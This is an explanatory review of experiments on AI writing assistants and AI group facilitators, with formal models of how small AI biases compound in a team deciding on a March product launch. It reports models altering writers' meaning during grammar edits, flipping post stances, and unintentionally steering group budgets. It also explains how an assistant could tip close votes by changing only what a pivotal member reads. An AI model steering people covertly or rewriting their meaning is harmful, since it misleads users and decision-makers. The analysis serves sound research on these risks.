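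The other study measured the opinions of 7,996 readers before and after they read a paragraph. AI-assisted paragraphs moved opinions 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than human ones did. The difference was 2.9 points for pairs with large distortions and was not significant for pairs with small ones.

Röttger and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that the distortion itself makes the AI text more trusted and persuasive. Another explanation is that the pairs with large distortions contained weaker human paragraphs. Their main study found that AI changes impressions most when the original is poor, and a poor paragraph is easy to improve on. Separating the two explanations would require varying the distortion while holding the quality of the original fixed. For a committee, the practical problem is similar either way. If the supporters of the March launch use the assistant and the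 doubters don't, the supporters' messages could gain a small advantage unrelated to suppliers or returns.

### Essays that models revised

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, used two sets of essays to study changes in meaning. (They also found that AI-written peer reviews at a machine-learning conference gave higher scores than human ones.)

For the first set, 100 Americans wrote about whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, to use however they liked. About half of the 55 relied on it heavily. The others generated less than 40% of their text with it, and 12 of them refused to use it for writing at all. Compared with people who had no access, the heavy users wrote neutral essays 68.9% more often. They felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but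 they were just as satisfied with them.

According to the abstract, extensive use "led to a nearly 70% increase" in neutral essays, which readers could easily misunderstand. The figure is a relative rise in the share of neutral essays, so it doesn't mean that 70% of essays were neutral. It also compares everyone in the group without AI with the roughly 27 people who chose to rely on the model. Someone with no firm view about money and happiness might both rely on the AI and write a neutral essay, even if the AI had no effect on her position. Comparing all 55 people who had access with all 45 who did not would avoid this problem, because assignment to those groups was random.

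The second set avoids that weakness. In 2021, before ChatGPT, 86 university students wrote essays for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert, and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts and the comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own. When asked for a general revision, the models cut pronoun use by 40% to 60%, while word types changed by less than 5% in the students' revisions. Without "I" and "we", an objection in a work message reads less like one that a particular colleague is prepared to defend.

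The researchers compared meaning using embeddings, which turn each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar content end up close together. They then reduced these lists to two dimensions to plot them. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions, while the models' revisions moved them much further and nearly all in the same direction.

Embeddings are an imperfect measure of meaning because they also reflect vocabulary and style. Putting an argument into formal language can change its embedding a lot without changing what it claims, and removing the word "not" can reverse a claim but may barely change the embedding. The plots are good evidence that the models rewrote the essays heavily and in similar ways, but someone has to read the essays to find out whether their arguments changed.

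Some essays changed in substance. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku was asked to fix the grammar, but it changed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and deleted "perhaps" from the second. The reason now contradicts the conclusion, and a reader who skims could take either as the student's view.

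The paper's most striking claim is that models alter meaning even when asked for minimal or grammar edits, but the instructions in its appendix weaken this claim. The "minimal" instruction was to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count, which isn't a request for minimal edits. The grammar instruction matched its label, but in the main comparison the model also received the expert's comments, which covered claims, evidence and reasoning, so it had two conflicting requests. Without the comments, grammar edits moved the essays only about a third as far on one of the embeddings. Staff who ask only for a grammar check and supply nothing else probably run a much smaller risk of altered meaning than the headline result implies.

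### More extreme or more neutral

Röttger and colleagues found that AI made people seem more extreme, and Abdulhai and colleagues found that heavy users wrote more neutral essays. The difference probably arises mainly because every writer in the UK study gave the model a position to express, whereas participants in the essay study could simply paste in the question and ask for an essay. Chatbots often answer a contested question by setting out both sides, and a person in a hurry may use that answer unchanged. A model may therefore sharpen a writer's stated position but produce a balanced text if the writer doesn't state one.

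The two studies also measured different things. Human readers rated how extreme each UK writer seemed, whereas GPT-4o sorted the money essays into for, against and neutral. The people who relied heavily on AI may have been less opinionated to begin with. Neither study tested the explanation directly by giving a model the same questions with and without the writer's position.

Both patterns could occur in the same work thread. An engineer who sends the assistant her objection might get back a firmer version, while a colleague who types "reply to this" might get a paragraph that weighs up March without committing to anything. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found that when models improve social media posts, their edits can also push the posts towards one side.

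AI editing also doesn't always make a text more cheerful. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) had several openly available models improve argumentative texts, including the essays on self-driving cars. The English texts became more negative in tone, while short German ones became strongly more positive. Abdulhai and colleagues counted emotional words in the same essays and found that their models increased both positive and negative words. The UK readers, by contrast, saw more optimism and less anger. A word count doesn't show what a writer feels hopeful or angry about, so the readers' impressions are a better guide to how a colleague would take a message.

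Huber and Niklaus also found that models seldom deleted whole sentences from the longer essays. Most often the models merged sentences, and on average they shortened these texts. This suggests that an objection could lose force without disappearing if a model merges it into a sentence about something else.

### Slant in accurate summaries

A summary can be accurate in every sentence and still favour one side through what it selects and emphasises. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this affects readers. The 1,912 participants read about a general strike in Seattle in 1919 and US student protests in 1968 for better representation of minorities in universities. Some read Wikipedia summaries and others read factually accurate summaries by GPT-4o. Everyone then answered questions on related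 issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate.

Readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47 on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), and readers of GPT-4o's ordinary summaries averaged 3.57, a small difference of about a seventh of a standard deviation. When the researchers had GPT-4o frame the events liberally, the average was 3.67, so deliberate slant had only about twice the effect of the ordinary summaries. A conservative framing lowered the average to 3.36.

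The experiment can't show how far either text was from neutral, because Wikipedia's editors also choose what to emphasise. It covered only two events, although Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o also framed a wider range of similar events in a liberal way. Karell said in Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) that the effects are modest but could compound for people who often ask chatbots for facts.

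A summary of an office thread differs from text about politics in ways that could matter more than the subject. People already have opinions about strikes, but a committee member may know nothing about the launch except what she reads in the summary. If the summary's statements are all true, checking them against the thread would not reveal the slant, so she would have to look for what was left out.

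### Tone and gendered language in work messages

In *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026) built a game in which players act as a human resources officer and write emails to handle awkward situations, such as refusing a new employee a private office without dampening his enthusiasm. GPT-4o plays the recipients and decides whether each email succeeds. Across more than 600 emails, people's writing varied widely in formality and empathy, while the models' writing was nearly always high in both. Emails that people wrote and models then rewrote moved towards the models' style, and the most unusual ones changed most.

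AI rewriting often raised the pass rate. People passed 23.5% of the time on their own, and in the private office scenario nearly all the emails passed after GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Haiku had rewritten them. But a model scored the messages, and other models sometimes scored them differently, so these results don't establish that a human recipient would have been happier with the rewritten versions.

Nguyen and colleagues also asked one model, Qwen 3, to rewrite its emails with as little empathy and formality as possible. It failed until they showed it examples written by people. Messages sometimes need to be blunt. The engineer's "I don't think we should commit to March" is useful to a committee because it is clearly an objection.

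The common style is also Western. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025), 118 people in India and the United States did four short writing tasks, including an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some got suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed, and the suggestions made the Indian participants write more like the Americans. The researchers had considered telling the model to give American suggestions, but found in a trial that it gave Western ones without being told to.

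Colleagues may also get different help from a model because they phrase their requests differently. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) had GPT-4 write two versions of each of 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters. One version had features that linguists associate with women's English, such as hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), "we" rather than "I", and adjectives like "lovely". The other had the opposite features. They then gave both versions to GPT-4, Gemma, Mistral and Llama and compared the replies.

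The requests with women-associated language mostly got replies in simpler words, especially for emails, and GPT-4's replies to them were less formal. Results for length were mixed across the models. The replies didn't differ in politeness or in how much authority they projected, although the requests differed greatly in politeness. Van Koevering and Field found that copying the style of the request explained only a modest part of the difference in replies.

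It is less clear that the women-associated requests got worse help. Van Koevering and Field treat longer words and harder sentences as signs of sophistication, but many managers would rather read the plain version. In their printed example, the request beginning "Let's compose an email together" also got a friendly opening addressed to the user before the draft. If their scores included such openings, part of the difference comes from the chat around the email rather than the email itself. The models they tested are now old, and the reworded requests were full of features that are uncommon in practice. Hedges appeared in about 5% of the real requests in the same collection, and tag questions in fewer than 1%.

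Employees would find it hard to discover a difference of this kind, because each sees only the reply to her own request. An employer who checked the assistant for gender bias only by swapping names could also miss it. When Van Koevering and Field repeated the test with an instruction to sign the message with a common man's or woman's name, the name made virtually no difference to the reply.

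## Experiments with AI facilitators in group decisions

Unlike a rewriting tool, which changes one person's message at a time, an AI facilitator posts to the whole group while people are still making up their minds. It can therefore affect which facts come up, whose proposal the group discusses and how soon they reach a decision. To measure these effects, researchers put groups of strangers in text chats, randomly give some groups a facilitator, and compare what the groups decide.

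Earlier AI mediators mostly worked outside the live conversation. The best known, the Habermas Machine (Tessler and colleagues, 2024), combined a small group's views into statements its members could agree on. According to Huq and colleagues, these statements increased agreement, but merely seeing one another's opinions did not have the same effect. Facilitators that join live discussions became practical once models were fast enough to keep up.

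### Hidden-profile tasks

Several of these experiments use a hidden-profile task, which goes back to work by the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus in the 1980s. A group has to choose one of several options. Some facts are on everyone's information sheet, and others are on only one person's. The researchers distribute the facts so that the best option stands out only when members combine their private facts.

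Groups are bad at sharing facts that only some members know. They spend much of their time on facts everybody already has, and people tend to mention facts that support the option they liked at the start. The facts about the March launch are also split between people, since the engineer knows about the late deliveries and the warehouse manager knows about the stuck returns. Either problem might look manageable to someone who hasn't heard about the other.

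Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had 414 people in groups of three choose a candidate for a university post. The right candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, and everyone knew this rule. The number of exceptional ratings that each member could see before the discussion was:

| Who is looking | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
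|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Member 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Member 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All three together | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Each member starts with a different favourite. They can establish that A is best only by telling one another what is on their sheets.

### A facilitator that did not know the answer

Córdova and colleagues randomly gave each of the 138 groups no facilitator, a shared facilitator, or a private assistant for each member. Only that member could see the private assistant's messages. Whenever new messages arrived, GPT-5 scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how much they would help: summarising the discussion, nudging a quiet member, or playing devil's advocate for a candidate the group was neglecting. If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote a message making that intervention and the software posted it. The model saw a candidate's ratings only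 if members mentioned them in the chat.

Without a facilitator, all three members chose the right candidate in 15 of 46 groups (32.6%). With either kind of facilitation, they did so in 26 of 46 (56.5%).

A group counted as successful only if it was unanimous, so these figures don't distinguish groups that agreed on the wrong candidate from groups that split. The paper doesn't give that breakdown, but it reports odds ratios for reaching unanimity, and one can work back from them:

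| Condition | Agreed on the right candidate | Agreed on a wrong candidate | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| No facilitator | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| Private assistants | 26 | 11 | 9 |
| Shared facilitator | 26 | 12 | 8 |

The largest change, shown in the last column, is that facilitated groups split much less often. The additional agreement was mostly on the right candidate. But among groups that agreed, 65% were right without a facilitator and 69% with one, which is hardly a difference. Wrong unanimous choices also became slightly more common, though the increase could be chance. Such choices matter to an organization because a manager gets no sign that something is unresolved, as they would from a split vote.

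Better sharing of information explains only part of the gain. On average, groups with the shared facilitator brought up 2.3 of the six private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without one. Groups with private assistants brought up 1.9, which was not a significant increase, yet they chose correctly as often as groups with the shared facilitator. Córdova and colleagues suggest that the private assistants may have helped people act on facts that had already come up.

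The facilitator also had an advantage that an office tool would usually lack. Its instructions listed the topics on which each member held private information, such as teaching and mentorship for one person and funding for another. It could therefore direct questions on each topic to the right person, even though it didn't have the ratings.

The devil's advocate did not have the right answer, so it had no reason to challenge one candidate less than the others. A facilitator that favoured one candidate could steer the group by challenging it only when members were agreeing on someone else, and each challenge would look like good practice. Private assistants make this harder to spot because members can't see what the AI has told their colleagues. Participants rated the shared facilitator higher on seven of eight questions, and some who had private assistants disliked that each member got different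 messages.

### More facts but no better decisions

A larger experiment at Microsoft Research had a less encouraging result. For *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,475 people for 281 five-person groups. Each group had to choose which of three fictional cities should host a sporting event. Across all 30 facts about the cities, good points minus bad ones came to 6 for Eldoron, 2 for Myloria and 0 for Cragnio. But each member's sheet listed only some of the facts, and on every sheet Myloria scored highest.

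The groups had ten minutes. Some had no help, some saw a single reminder to share what they knew, some had a sixth participant as facilitator, and some had GPT-4o, which posted a message every 90 seconds. The human and AI facilitators had the same core instructions, to make sure everyone was heard and to keep track of pros and cons. Neither had any facts about the cities.

Groups with GPT-4o mentioned about three more facts than groups without help. All five members contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the GPT-4o groups, compared with 39% of the unaided groups. But 23% of the GPT-4o groups chose Eldoron, compared with 31% of the unaided groups and 30% of those with a human facilitator. These differences in choice are small enough to be chance, so it is unclear whether the AI helped or hurt the decisions.

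Many groups had the information they needed and still chose badly. If the groups with GPT-4o had added up the facts that came out in their discussions, 63% would have picked Eldoron. Their choices followed the facts about Myloria more closely than those about the other cities. Alsobay and colleagues can't tell why from their data, but people may have kept judging everything from the standpoint of their first favourite.

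Several differences could explain why facilitation helped in the hiring task but not in the city task. In the hiring task, one member favoured the right candidate from the start and the other two disagreed with each other. In the city task, everyone started with the same wrong favourite. About 90% of the city groups were unanimous about what they had decided, so there were few splits for a facilitator to resolve. Resolving splits was most of what the facilitators achieved in the hiring task. GPT-4o also followed a timetable, had no instruction to challenge an early consensus, and is an older model than GPT-5.

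Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. For the March launch, the team's starting preferences probably matter most. A team that already leans towards March resembles the city groups, so a facilitator that only collects everyone's facts might produce fuller notes without changing the decision.

### Charity budgets and restated proposals

Most decisions at work have no correct answer to check against. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, examined group choices of this kind. In two experiments, 879 people in groups of three divided $7,200 of real donations among nine charities. Each group held three five-minute chats, each about three of the charities. Members set their own split before and after each chat, and groups that agreed more closely had more influence on the final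 payout.

The first experiment, with 204 people, compared three models given the same short instructions. The second, with 675 people, used only Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each group had one chat without a facilitator, one with a facilitator that summarised, and one with a facilitator that stepped in when it noticed signs of trouble, such as a silent member or a hasty agreement.

Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement. Agreement had little room to rise, because the typical group without a facilitator already reached the maximum score.

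The groups' decisions did appear to change. The Global Fund for Women's share was 5.5 percentage points lower with the facilitator that watched for trouble and 3.8 points lower with the summariser. If a firm were dividing $1 million between three projects, shifts of that size would cost one of them $55,000 or $38,000. The instructions for both facilitators described them as neutral and told them not to introduce their own ideas, so if the effect is real, it is unintended steering.

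The evidence for steering is tentative. Parisi and colleagues planned the study around agreement and describe the steering analysis as exploratory. With nine charities and two facilitators there are 18 comparisons, and about one would pass the usual 5% test by chance. Both shifts passed a much stricter test (p < 0.001), so the number of comparisons alone doesn't explain them.

Two other weaknesses are harder to dismiss. Members of the same group usually ended with nearly identical splits, so if the test counted each person separately, it counted each group's decision three times. Each group also discussed each charity only once, so the comparison is between different sets of roughly 75 groups, and the groups that had a facilitator for that chat may have liked the charity less to begin with. Comparing how far people moved from their own first split would be more convincing. The result justifies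 running a preregistered test, but it is too weak to estimate how far a facilitator shifts a budget.

Facilitators often restated the splits that people had suggested, including unusual ones. Parisi and colleagues propose that this may have made an outlier seem like a serious option or given the group a number to start from. It is easy to imagine the same thing happening in an ordinary meeting.

In one chat from the first experiment, three people discussed two animal charities and a charity that houses orphans. One had given the orphans 20%. Another had given them nothing, but added that he or she could "definitely change". Gemini repeated both splits and noted that the second gave the orphans 0%. The first person then said that splitting everything between the animals would be fine too. Gemini proposed a 50/50/0 split and asked whether anyone wanted to argue for a small share for the orphans.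 Its proposal gave the orphans nothing, as the second person had initially preferred, even though that person had been happy to change. All three members preferred animals, though, so they might have chosen this split without Gemini.

At a launch meeting, someone might say the team could ship in February if it had to. If the AI facilitator then lists February, March and April as options, March looks like the moderate choice, even though no one seriously wanted February.

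Little besides the transcripts supports this explanation. The shifts were larger for charities on which unaided groups varied more, which fits the idea that outliers matter, but chance differences are also larger where allocations vary more. Restating an outlier doesn't explain the direction of the shift, since repetition should help a generous proposal as much as a stingy one. The summariser, whose main job was to restate what people had said, also produced the smaller of the two drops. A direct test would have the facilitator repeat randomly chosen proposals and check whether those gained support.

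### The illusion of inclusion

Parisi and colleagues also describe an "illusion of inclusion". People who preferred a chat with a facilitator often said they did so because it made sure everyone was heard. But the number of messages each member wrote varied about as much with a facilitator as without one (a variance of 2.4 with the summariser, 2.1 with the other facilitator and 2.2 with none), and members together wrote slightly fewer messages when there was a facilitator, 14 per chat instead of 15. The facilitator wrote around half of all the words in the second experiment. In the first, Gemini and GPT-5 mini each wrote more than 80% as facilitators.

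The evidence for the illusion is mixed. All participants rated the statement "I felt heard and understood during the discussion" from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either kind. The remarks about inclusion came from participants explaining why they liked a facilitated chat best. The paper also reports greater trust in the process, but none of its survey questions was about trust, and satisfaction was the same in all three conditions. Some participants wrongly credited the facilitator with making the discussion more even, but it is doubtful that participants in general felt more included.

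An AI facilitator can sometimes get more people to contribute. GPT-4o did this in the city task, where groups were larger and it addressed a member by name in 68% of its messages. Participants had mixed feelings about being named, and one felt singled out. A manager who wants to know whether a meeting assistant helps quiet staff take part should check who contributed, because neither a satisfaction survey nor the assistant's polite invitations will show this.

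### A junior's objection in the AI's words

The groups described above had no boss. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) created a hierarchy by randomly assigning 96 Korean participants to 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors appeared to control whether the junior got a bonus, but everyone received the same pay. The groups chose a new team leader or a contractor, and their role descriptions led seniors to prefer the safe option and juniors the ambitious one.

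Every group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half of the groups, GPT-4o posted its own counterarguments to the majority view. In the other half, it also relayed the junior's private messages as its own opinion, and only the junior knew about this channel. This was meant to protect juniors by preventing others from telling their objections apart from the AI's.

Juniors felt less psychologically safe (free to disagree) and more marginalised with the private channel. They rated their psychological safety at 3.17 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.25 without AI and 4.08 when the AI only made its own counterarguments. The seniors' comments suggest why. One said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." If the seniors ignored a junior's point in this way, she could not say that it was hers. She also had to wait for the AI's next turn, which came after every eighth message,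 and the discussion might have moved on by then.

The evidence is weak for Lee and colleagues' claim that the private channel increased juniors' participation. Juniors typed more characters with the channel (709 against 578), but they didn't send more messages, and the difference in characters was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Only 12 juniors rated the private channel.

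The groups followed the seniors' preference in about 80% of cases, and Lee and Lee report that this held in every condition, including the one without AI. Seniors were three of the four members, so a simple vote would usually have gone their way, and neither task had a right answer, so the junior's option was not necessarily better. Still, the result shows that passing on an objection does not guarantee that it will influence the decision.

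This seems to conflict with the charity study, where repetition by the AI supposedly made a proposal more influential. One difference is that Gemini often named the person whose split it was repeating, whereas the seniors thought they were reading a machine's opinion. The charity groups also had no seniors and had an incentive to agree. If attribution explains the conflicting results, an assistant that posts "Has anyone considered supplier delays?" as its own thought would help the engineer less than one that says she raised the problem and gives her figures. No one has compared the two approaches directly.

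### Influence before the discussion and between discussions

An AI can also affect a group without posting anything in the group's chat. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 1,173 people discussed US policies, such as work requirements for Medicaid, in groups of three. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they thought, what they actually knew and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing on their own, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

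Groups that had used the chatbot then had better discussions, according to a standard index that gives higher scores for justified arguments and respect for counterarguments. About 62% of them scored above the typical group that had watched the video. The benefit was mainly in groups whose members disagreed. However, Google's Gemma 4 both ran the reflection sessions and scored the discussions. Li and colleagues checked its scores against another Google model and had people check 108 messages, but Gemma 4 might still have given higher scores to participants who had picked up the chatbot's way of arguing.

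The opinion data are more relevant to steering. Before the group discussion, 30% of chatbot users changed their rating of the policy, compared with 17% of those who watched the video. By the end of the experiment, chatbot users and video viewers had shifted their ratings by about the same amount and in the same direction on average. The chatbot seems to have led people to change their minds sooner without pushing them towards one side.

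The AI facilitator was instructed to be strictly neutral, so this result doesn't show what a slanted version would do. Slanted suggestions shifted the opinions of people writing essays, and a slanted chat before a meeting might do the same. Colleagues who later read the minutes would see each person's sincere view but no sign of the earlier chat.

An AI assistant might affect who stays in a conversation together. Huq and colleagues ran 80 sessions in which 711 people discussed a controversial topic over four rounds and could switch groups after each one. Without AI, people with similar opinions stayed clustered together. GPT-4o's suggestions didn't significantly change this when the model was told to reinforce each user's stance. When it was told to look for common ground, the correlation between the opinions of people in the same group fell by 0.135 on a scale from −1 to 1.

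Only 6.4% of participants changed their stance at any point. The groups became more mixed because people sorted themselves differently, and the more positive tone of the conversations seems to have caused this. A quarter of the people offered common-ground suggestions never used one, but the heaviest users of AI also sent the most messages, so the AI's tone still reached the others. Showing people the same advice as a written instruction had no detectable effect on the network, though Huq and colleagues tested this in a separate experiment almost a year later.

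Employees can't change teams every three minutes, but they can choose which channels to read and which optional meetings to attend. An engineer who raises doubts about March and always gets a brisk reply reinforcing the opposing stance may stop attending. The next meeting would then be more united, even though no one had changed their opinion of the supplier.

### Strangers and standing teams

Parisi and colleagues defend their five-minute chats as a model of stand-up meetings and quick committee votes, which rarely have a human facilitator. The length is realistic, but people in a stand-up know one another and the project. Participants in the charity study were strangers, identified by names like Badger and Alligator, and would never have to carry out what they decided.

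A facilitator's behaviour should carry over from experiments to workplaces better than people's responses to it. A model that repeats every number people mention, or writes most of the words in a chat, will probably do so in an office too, but whether anyone follows it depends on the team. Colleagues often know whose estimates to ignore, so restating an outlier should influence them less than it influences strangers. This protects only people who know who made the proposal. A committee member who reads "options discussed: February, March, April" in the minutes is in much the same position as a stranger, because the minutes don't show who suggested each month.

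Hierarchy could make the effects larger or smaller. The Korean seniors found it easy to ignore the AI, but they had met the junior that day and did not expect to work with either again. In a firm, a junior who corrects the facilitator's notes may be correcting a tool that her manager chose, a situation that role-play with strangers can't reproduce.

The largest gap in these experiments is repeated use. They lasted one session, while a standing team might use the same facilitator every day for a year. Small shifts could add up if they went in the same direction, or the team could learn the facilitator's tendencies and discount them. Opinions of the tool might also change. In the city task, people tended to prefer whichever kind of facilitation they had just experienced, so their approval may reflect familiarity more than usefulness.

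Evidence from real colleagues is scarce. Córdova and colleagues cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which professionals from one company developed product ideas with or without an AI "teammate". Individuals with the AI performed about as well as teams without it, but adding the AI to teams did not significantly improve their performance. The experiment measured the quality of ideas, so the AI could have changed which idea a team picked without affecting the result.

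## Mathematical models of how a mediator can shift a group's decision

Mathematical models show what determines how far small shifts add up, although they can't replace a long-term study of a team that uses the same mediator every day. The worked examples below use invented figures for the team planning the March launch. An opinion of 0 means complete opposition to launching in March, and 1 means complete support.

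### The bias that language models add to posts

The model of repeated influence builds on a measurement from *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. Stratis Tsirtsis and four colleagues had nine language models from five families (Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen) write social media posts on 13 contested topics, such as gun control, nuclear energy and feminism. In one task the models improved real tweets, and in the other they turned a one-sentence argument into a post. The system prompt asked them to keep the user's voice and meaning.

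The researchers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing its embedding with the average embeddings of human-written texts on each side. Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model, moved tweets towards "in favour" on five of six topics and towards "against" on the sixth, atheism. The researchers had sampled posts evenly from both sides, so the changes would have roughly cancelled out if the AI had only made posts more emphatic. The other language models behaved similarly, although the bias was not statistically significant for a few pairs of model and topic.

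These averages exclude posts that changed sides, on the grounds that users would be unlikely to share a post that contradicts them. Gemma turned 61% of the tweets against feminism into posts that scored as favourable, and GPT-5.6 Luna, the study's only proprietary model, did so with 19%. Both turned fewer than 1% of favourable tweets into unfavourable posts. In one climate example, a tweet about cracking ice ended with the hashtag "climatechangehoax", while the improved version warned about thinning Arctic ice and ended with "ClimateAction". The tweet was sarcastic, and work email usually isn't, so complete reversals should be rarer in an office.

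The scores measure how confidently the software assigns a text to one side, which isn't quite the same as how strong the opinion is. One person tweeted that everybody kept asking about them becoming a vicar, and that it might actually happen. This scored 0.23 on atheism, and the AI's version, which asked for prayers, scored 0.06. A reader probably wouldn't see stronger opposition to atheism in the AI's version. The software classified about 87% of the original tweets correctly, but no people rated the edited ones. The scores do seem to reflect a real difference, because the biases shifted in the expected directions when the researchers added a conservative or liberal leaning to the system prompt.

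Tsirtsis and colleagues also asked each language model for its opinion on each topic. These opinions correlated moderately (.41) with the bias in the models' edits. On atheism, the models expressed favourable opinions but edited posts against it. An employer who wants to know whether an assistant favours outsourcing therefore can't find out just by asking it. The study covered public controversies, so it gives no estimate of bias on launch dates or budgets.

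### How repeated influence enlarges a small bias

Tsirtsis and colleagues then added an AI editor to a model of social influence that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. In every round, each person averages the opinion she started with and the opinions she reads from others:

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ f(xⱼ(t))

Here xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion in round t. Her stubbornness, λᵢ, is the weight she keeps on her starting opinion. Wᵢⱼ is the share of her attention that goes to person j, and her shares add up to 1. The function f represents the AI, which turns the opinion a colleague holds into the opinion that others read. For the algebra, Tsirtsis and colleagues use a straight line:

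f(x) = m x + (1 − m) ν

The number m, between 0 and 1, is the share of the writer's opinion that survives editing, and ν is the opinion that the AI leaves unchanged. If m is 0.9 and ν is 0.8, the opinion colleagues read is 0.9 times the writer's opinion plus 0.1 times 0.8. This has the same effect as adding an "invisible neighbor" who influences everyone and whose opinion never changes.

Suppose the team's average opinion is 0.5. Editing everyone's message once moves the average by (1 − m)(ν − 0.5), which is 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.03. Call this one-off bias B. To find where the average ends up after many rounds, assume that everyone is equally stubborn, that everyone has the same total influence on the others, and that the AI edits every message. Without AI, the average would then stay at 0.5. With it, let s be the eventual shift. Once the average has moved by s, the edited messages differ from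 the starting average by ms + B, and people give those messages a weight of 1 − λ. The average stops moving when

s = (1 − λ)(ms + B)

and solving for s gives

s = B × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

With λ at 0.3, the fraction is 0.7 / 0.37, or about 1.9, so the bias of 0.03 grows to about 0.057. The team ends at 0.557.

This growth takes several rounds. The average has moved by only 0.021 after one round, because people still give 30% of the weight to their starting opinion. It has moved by 0.034 after two rounds and 0.051 after five. A team that exchanges one round of emails and then votes would see no amplification. Amplification also requires people to be fairly open to influence. With m at 0.9, the eventual shift is smaller than the one-off bias if stubbornness is above about 0.47.

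Assuming equal influence is unrealistic for a firm. A boss who gets most of the attention doesn't change the result if everyone starts with the same opinion. When opinions differ, the AI most affects people who listen mainly to colleagues whose opinions are far from ν. A team that follows a sceptical manager whose opinion is 0.2 would therefore shift more than the formula predicts, because each edit raises the manager's apparent opinion by 0.06.

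The straight line is also a simplification, because it always brings opinions closer to ν, whereas Röttger and colleagues found that AI editing makes people look more extreme.

Bias can also build up in an office without any back-and-forth, because one assistant may handle the same message several times. With the same m and ν, a message at 0.5 moves to 0.53 when the assistant rewrites it, 0.557 when it summarises the thread and 0.581 when it writes the minutes. The total shift is larger than the team's after endless rounds of discussion, although it affects what the committee reads rather than what the team believes.

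For a more realistic test, Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated opinions on a Twitter network of about 81,000 accounts, replacing the straight line with curves fitted to Gemma's edits. They assumed that 60% of users had the AI edit every post in all 100 rounds. The average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias.

That figure is the maximum over many combinations of settings. The shift grew as the simulated users became less stubborn, and it was largest when opinion was almost evenly split and the AI favoured the minority. In the straight-line version, the multiplier cannot exceed (1 − λ)/λ, so a multiplier of 8.9 would require people to give their own starting opinion a weight of about a tenth or less. An engineer who has watched two of three deliveries arrive late would surely give her own opinion more weight than that. The multiplier is the ratio of the shift to the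 bias, so even at 8.9, a one-off bias of 0.01 would produce a shift of only 0.089.

The researchers also tried a version of the model in which people became less stubborn when their peers disagreed with them and used AI less as they became more opinionated. Opinion still shifted in the AI's direction. The shift was larger when opinionated people cut back on AI more sharply, even though more AI use had increased the shift in the main simulations. The paper doesn't explain this difference, which is a reason not to treat the simulations as precise forecasts.

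### Close votes

When a group divides a budget, a small push produces a small change, as in the charity experiment, but in a yes-or-no vote it can either reverse the result or leave it unchanged. Suppose five committee members hold opinions of 0.20, 0.35, 0.48, 0.65 and 0.80, and each votes for March if her opinion is at least 0.5. March loses by three votes to two. If an assistant raises every opinion by 0.03, the middle member reaches 0.51 and March wins by three to two. If she had started at 0.40, the same push would have raised her only to 0.43, and March would still have lost.

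Only the middle member's distance from 0.5 matters here. If her opinion is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8, a push of 0.03 reverses about one decision in twenty, and a push of 0.057 reverses nearly one in ten. A firm that makes hundreds of such decisions a year could have a fair number reversed, even though most would be unaffected. Nobody has measured how close ordinary committee votes are, so the real rate could be much higher or lower.

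An assistant could get the same result by changing only what the middle member reads. The average shift across the five members would then be 0.006 instead of 0.03, which would be much harder to detect. If the decision had to be unanimous, small pushes would be nearly useless for getting a project approved, because they would have to win over the member at 0.20.

Edits with no directional bias can also reverse close votes. If an assistant randomly moved the middle member's position up or down by 0.03, it would reverse some decisions in each direction. This would make decisions worse, but over many votes it would favour neither side.

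A mediator's influence also depends on how the group counts opinions. If the members vote, the mediator has to change what they think, and in the 2023 writing experiment, opinions shifted less than half as much as texts. If a manager reads five emails and estimates how much support there is, the mediator can shift the decision by changing only the wording.

### A summariser that recommends too often

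In the models so far, the mediator changes how strongly people seem to hold an opinion. A summariser can also affect a decision by choosing which cases to report favourably. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) is the standard analysis. Its example is a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty. The same numbers work for a committee that approves projects.

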